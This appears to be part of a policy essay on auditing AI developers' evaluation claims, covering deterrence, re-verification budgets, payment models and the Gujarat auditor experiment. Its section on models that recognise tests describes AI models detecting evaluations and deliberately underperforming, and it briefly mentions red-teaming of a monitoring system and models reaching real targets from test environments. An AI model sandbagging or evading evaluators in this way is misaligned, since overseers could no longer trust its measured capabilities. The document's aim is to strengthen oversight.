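An auditor does not have to catch every false report if the fear of being caught is enough to prevent most of them. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Applied to a developer that cares only about money, misreporting does not pay if:

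chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose a false score would let a developer release its model early and earn an extra $2 million. If the developer falsified ten of 200 results and the auditor repeated 20 at random, the chance of detection would be 66 per cent, so the penalty would have to exceed about $3 million to deter it. If it needed to falsify only one result, the chance would be 10 per cent and the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would be too small even if detection were certain. Always repeating the result that matters most would therefore deter falsification more than a moderate increase in the fine.

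The auditor's own incentives can undermine this calculation. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to pay for a check and the inspected party decides whether to break the rules. If the inspector always checks, nobody cheats, but then the inspector is tempted to save money by skipping checks, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In the simplest version, both parties vary their choices, and the inspected party cheats just often enough to make checking worth the cost. If a check costs a twentieth of what catching a false report is worth to the auditor, the developer misreports one time in 20. A higher penalty doesn't change that rate, because the auditor responds by checking less often.

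Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed in *Inspection Games* (2002) that an inspector can often induce the other party to follow the rules by committing to a strategy and announcing it in advance. An audit agreement should therefore keep secret which results the auditor will repeat but fix how many, so that the auditor cannot save money by repeating fewer.

The condition applies only to people who know that their report is false. Irregular's staff apparently didn't know that their network was open, so a larger penalty could have made them more careful but could not have deterred a lie. Heavy penalties for honest errors may encourage people to hide them, so an agreement should penalize a promptly corrected error much less than a concealed one.

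Nobody can calculate the two sides of the condition precisely either. A developer that is caught could lose customers, investors and staff as well as having to pay a fine, which makes deterrence stronger than the example suggests. But the gain could also be far more than $2 million if an early release helped the developer overtake a rival. The person who alters the score may not bear the penalty, so an employee whose bonus depends on the release date might take a risk that would be foolish for the company.

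A developer could also lower the chance of detection by refusing auditors access to its records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. This would make hiding the records less attractive.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might hold back and so look less capable or better behaved than it is. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI sorts the risk of loss of control into tiers. Its example for the lowest tier is a model that can tell, if prompted, that it is being evaluated, and may subtly underperform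 when instructed. A model in the next tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods.

Repeating the same test would not reveal that a model is deliberately failing it. Suppose a model can complete half of a set of exercises, but recognises 30 per cent of them as tests and fails those on purpose. If it recognises easy and hard exercises equally often, it will score about 35 per cent, below a threshold of 40 per cent. An honest developer and an honest auditor would both get roughly that score, and more runs would make them more confident in the wrong number. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It is sensible to treat repeated results the same way, since two low scores that agree may share the same fault.

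An auditor therefore has to change the test. It can remove signs that the task is artificial, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy file system, and see whether the score rises. It can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting distinctive data in the questions, so that evaluators can later check whether a developer trained a model on those questions. A model trained on the questions may recognise the test more easily, and its score would be unreliable even if it did not hold back.

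Records of real use also provide evidence, because they show how the model performs on the tasks people give it. The developer has to supply these records, and the auditor needs a way to examine them without exposing customers' private data. If they show the model succeeding at the kind of task it failed in the test, the earlier finding should lapse immediately, even if the model is unchanged and the next scheduled repeat is months away.

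## What re-verification costs and who should pay for it

An auditor that repeats 50 tests instead of 20 is more likely to find an error, but somebody has to pay for the extra work. Besides the cost of running the model again, skilled people have to set up the tests and examine the results, and the developer may have to delay a release while they do so. Who pays also matters, because an auditor whose income depends on the company it checks has a reason to please it.

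### What each part of the work costs

Model usage is the easiest cost to estimate. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes its cost figures from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard for AI agents that write software. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, or very roughly a dollar a task. One pass through a related test, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Each figure covers one run with one set-up, so an auditor who runs every task ten times should expect to pay about ten times as much.

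The cost also depends heavily on the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but the price for some models had risen to thousands of dollars. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. All these figures are for ordinary software tests, and a hacking exercise that runs for hundreds of steps could cost much more per attempt.

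*EarlyEval* proposes to save money by predicting a run's outcome from its early steps and then stopping the run. In its trials, stopping early preserved the agents' success rates and rankings. The method could suit routine capability scores, but it would be a poor way to check whether a model stays inside its test environment. In Irregular's simulations, models usually reached real targets only after hundreds of steps, so an auditor who stopped the runs early would have missed most of those attacks.

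AI models can judge the records of a test cheaply while it runs, but having them reread the records later can be expensive. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), researchers used AI models to conduct and judge simulated audits. Judging the conversations during the runs cost only 2 to 5 per cent as much as producing them. The researchers later had two frontier models reread every transcript, at an estimated cost of $9,000 to $17,000, and one comparison that needed thousands of judgements cost $12,800. An auditor should therefore decide what to look for before the first reading.

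Checking the questions for faults is cheaper still. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI checker that examines test tasks for about $0.60 each, or $200 to $400 for a set of 500. At that price, checking the 200 questions in the invented biology test would cost about $120. A biologist would still have to confirm whatever the checker flagged.

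Expert time costs far more. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, which adds up to six person-weeks, or about 240 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $36,000. Evaluators also lose some of their time to avoidable problems. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, severe limits on how fast evaluators can query a model, and developers who invalidate earlier results by updating a model midway through a test.

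Human baselines also take many hours to collect. For HCAST, a set of 189 tasks that METR published in 2025, people made 563 attempts that took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, their pay would come to more than $150,000. An evaluator can reuse a baseline for later models as long as the tasks stay the same, which lowers the cost per evaluation.

Secure facilities require staff time as well as equipment. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator with such rules cannot quickly bring in a colleague when a test falls behind schedule.

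The auditor's invoice doesn't include the time the developer's engineers spend providing access and answering questions, or the sales the developer may lose if it delays the release.

### A budget for one model release

Suppose a developer reports 200 results before releasing a model, and an auditor repeats either a tenth or a quarter of them. Each result is the model's success rate on one hacking exercise over ten attempts. The prices in this budget are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

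| Cost | Assumption | Repeat 20 results | Repeat 50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | $50 per attempt | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Expert time on each result | 6 hours at $150 | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Human baselines | 3 people for 3 hours each at $100 | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Transcript review | $20 per transcript | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer's staff, for each result | 1 hour at $200 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
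| Expert time on set-up and report | 240 hours at $150 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Secure facilities | A share of the yearly cost | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer's staff, for access and questions | 120 hours at $200 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| **Total before any release delay** | | **$154,000** | **$235,000** |

The transcript price assumes that an AI model reads every record for $5 and an expert spends an hour on every tenth one.

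The first five costs total $2,700 for each result repeated, and the last three total $100,000 whatever the sample size. Repeating 50 results instead of 20 therefore adds $81,000, or 53 per cent, to the total. If ten of the 200 results were wrong, the larger sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 66 per cent for the smaller sample.

The totals depend most on the computing budget. If the auditor gave the model ten times as much computing power, so that each attempt cost $500, the totals would rise to $244,000 and $460,000, and model usage would be the largest item. An auditor who cut the computing budget to save money might miss an ability that the model shows only when it has more time. The developer can reduce this cost by providing free access, since running its own model costs it less than it charges customers.

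A release delay could cost several times the rest of the budget. Suppose repeating 20 results delays the release by one week and repeating 50 delays it by two, and each week costs a large developer $1 million in profit. The delay would then cost $1 million or $2 million. The developer might earn some of that profit later, because customers who wanted the new model would wait. If the auditor found a dangerous error, the delay would have prevented harm.

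A developer that expects to lose $1 million for each week of delay will press its auditor to hurry. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. The parties can reduce the pressure by starting the audit on a nearly finished model while the developer completes its own work, but someone then has to check that the final version is not materially different. They can also repeat the tests with results nearest a danger threshold before release and leave the less important ones until afterwards.

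### The burden on a small developer

A bill of $154,000 is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but about 3 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. Halving the sample to ten results would save the start-up only $27,000, because most of the bill is fixed.

Testing frontier models, for example on hacking or biology, costs much more than the assessments the EU had in mind for ordinary high-risk systems such as recruitment software. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the supplier of such a system €3,000 to €7,500.

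Large developers might gain from expensive rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) acknowledged that a testing regime that is hard to administer could favour companies with greater resources. Anthropic wanted tests to be light enough not to disadvantage small companies, and to apply only to the models that take the most computing power to build. Illinois, New York and California have similarly limited the main duties in their laws to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

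A revenue threshold protects small companies, but a start-up with little revenue could still build a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Lowering the fixed costs would be safer than exempting the start-up from testing. If three small developers split the $76,000 for set-up, reporting and secure facilities equally, repeating 20 results would cost each of them about $103,000. Sharing would work only if they used much the same tests. They would also need to check the shared facility carefully, because a fault there could affect all of them, as when all four of Irregular's affected customers relied on environments from the same supplier.

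High prices also mean that fewer outsiders can check a developer's claims without being invited. *The Price of Progress* cites a long-document test that cost $5,000 to run on GPT-4, and argues that such costs put independent and academic testing out of reach. Private firms with more capital have taken over some of this work, and they may have commercial reasons to choose one test over another.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

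OpenAI's policy of never making a fee depend on the findings removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. If several evaluators compete for the work, each could gain from a reputation for leniency, or offer a lower price by doing fewer tests.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. An outsider judging an evaluator's independence therefore needs to know who chose it, who set its fee and who can dismiss it, as well as who paid it.

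### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

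The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' plant readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
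4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

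The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new system still reported far more plants as just below the particle limit than the colleges did.

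About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Plants slightly over a limit had little reason to clean up even when the auditor told the truth. Similarly, an honest AI audit may not change a developer's behaviour unless a bad result has consequences.

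Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Why the experiment cannot credit payment alone

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed to the 80 per cent reduction. An AI company that paid its usual auditor through a central fund, but changed nothing else, could not cite the Gujarat results as support.

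The parts probably depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have attracted more work no matter who paid them. If nobody had checked the readings, auditors could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent numbers. If the fee had been too low to cover the measurements, random assignment alone would not have made auditors take them.

The study has some evidence about individual parts of the new system, but from comparisons that the researchers did not randomise. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. No similar evidence isolates the effect of the central pool. Research funding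 filled that pool, so the experiment also did not test whether companies would accept a levy.

The accuracy bonus may be the hardest part to copy for AI. Auditors and checkers in Gujarat used the same standard methods, so a large difference between their results was a good sign of a false report. But two honest AI evaluators can get different scores because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A bonus for agreeing with the checker could therefore pay the better evaluator less. A fair scheme would reward an evaluator who demonstrates an ability the checker missed.

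Random assignment would also be harder. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, all certified for the same kind of job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI evaluation probably employ only a few hundred people in total, and those organisations differ in expertise. A random draw could send a specialist in deceptive models to run a biology test. The draw would have to be limited to evaluators qualified for the particular risk, and for some risks there may be only one or two.

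### Five ways to pay for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the audited company but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The main proposals change different parts of the relationship:

| Remedy | Where the money comes from | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A levy on developers | Whoever runs the pool | Large contributors may gain influence over it |
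| Assignment by a regulator | The developer, at a fixed fee | The regulator | Few evaluators are qualified |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A government body | Budgets and priorities change |
| Payment by insurers | Developers' premiums | The insurer | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
| Unpaid review | Donors | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | The developer still controls access |

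A levy on revenue would spread the cost according to ability to pay. At 0.01 per cent, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would contribute $2 million, enough for eight checks at the $235,000 price. A start-up with $5 million would contribute $500. But the largest developers would provide nearly all the money and might expect a say in how the pool spent it. An independent body should therefore run the pool, and no contributor should be able to withhold its share because it disliked a report.

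Having a regulator assign evaluators addresses the conflict of interest more directly, because a lenient evaluator would gain no extra work from its clients. Developers would object to opening their systems to an organisation they had not chosen, especially one that also worked for a competitor. The regulator could let them reject an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest, but not simply for being strict. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. AI evaluators probably need that time, because they could not learn a developer's systems in a few days.

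Public funding already supports one of the largest evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, it reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments should fund testing bodies, partly because some national security tests require classified information. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to check the products of very rich companies. A government that wants to attract AI investment also has a reason to avoid bad news. Public money does not make an evaluator competent either, as the UK institute's test failure in July showed.

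Insurers need to know how likely a loss is, so they have a stronger reason than the developer to pay for an accurate answer. This is why Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion. It would have little financial reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger catastrophe, or at any harm its policy excludes.

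METR is the leading example of unpaid review. According to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it also has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it uses the companies' models for free. Brundage and colleagues describe the field as a whole as relying on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

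Companies have still let METR in even though it refuses payment, but this approach may be hard to expand because donors would have to keep paying for work that profitable companies could afford. Sceptics could also suspect that donors who worry about AI prefer alarming findings. A developer could withdraw its free access, which in the budget above would cost the evaluator $10,000 for a sample of 20, or $250,000 for a sample of 50 with the larger computing budget.

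Most developers and evaluators cannot wait for a levy or a new regulator, but they can copy parts of the Gujarat package by contract. The developer could pay a fixed fee for several years into an account that a third party controls, and give up the right to dismiss the evaluator except for misconduct or poor work. A second organisation, which the developer did not choose, could then repeat a fifth of the evaluator's results without saying in advance which ones. For a sample of 20 results, repeating four would cost $10,800 at the budget's prices, plus the second organisation's set-up costs.
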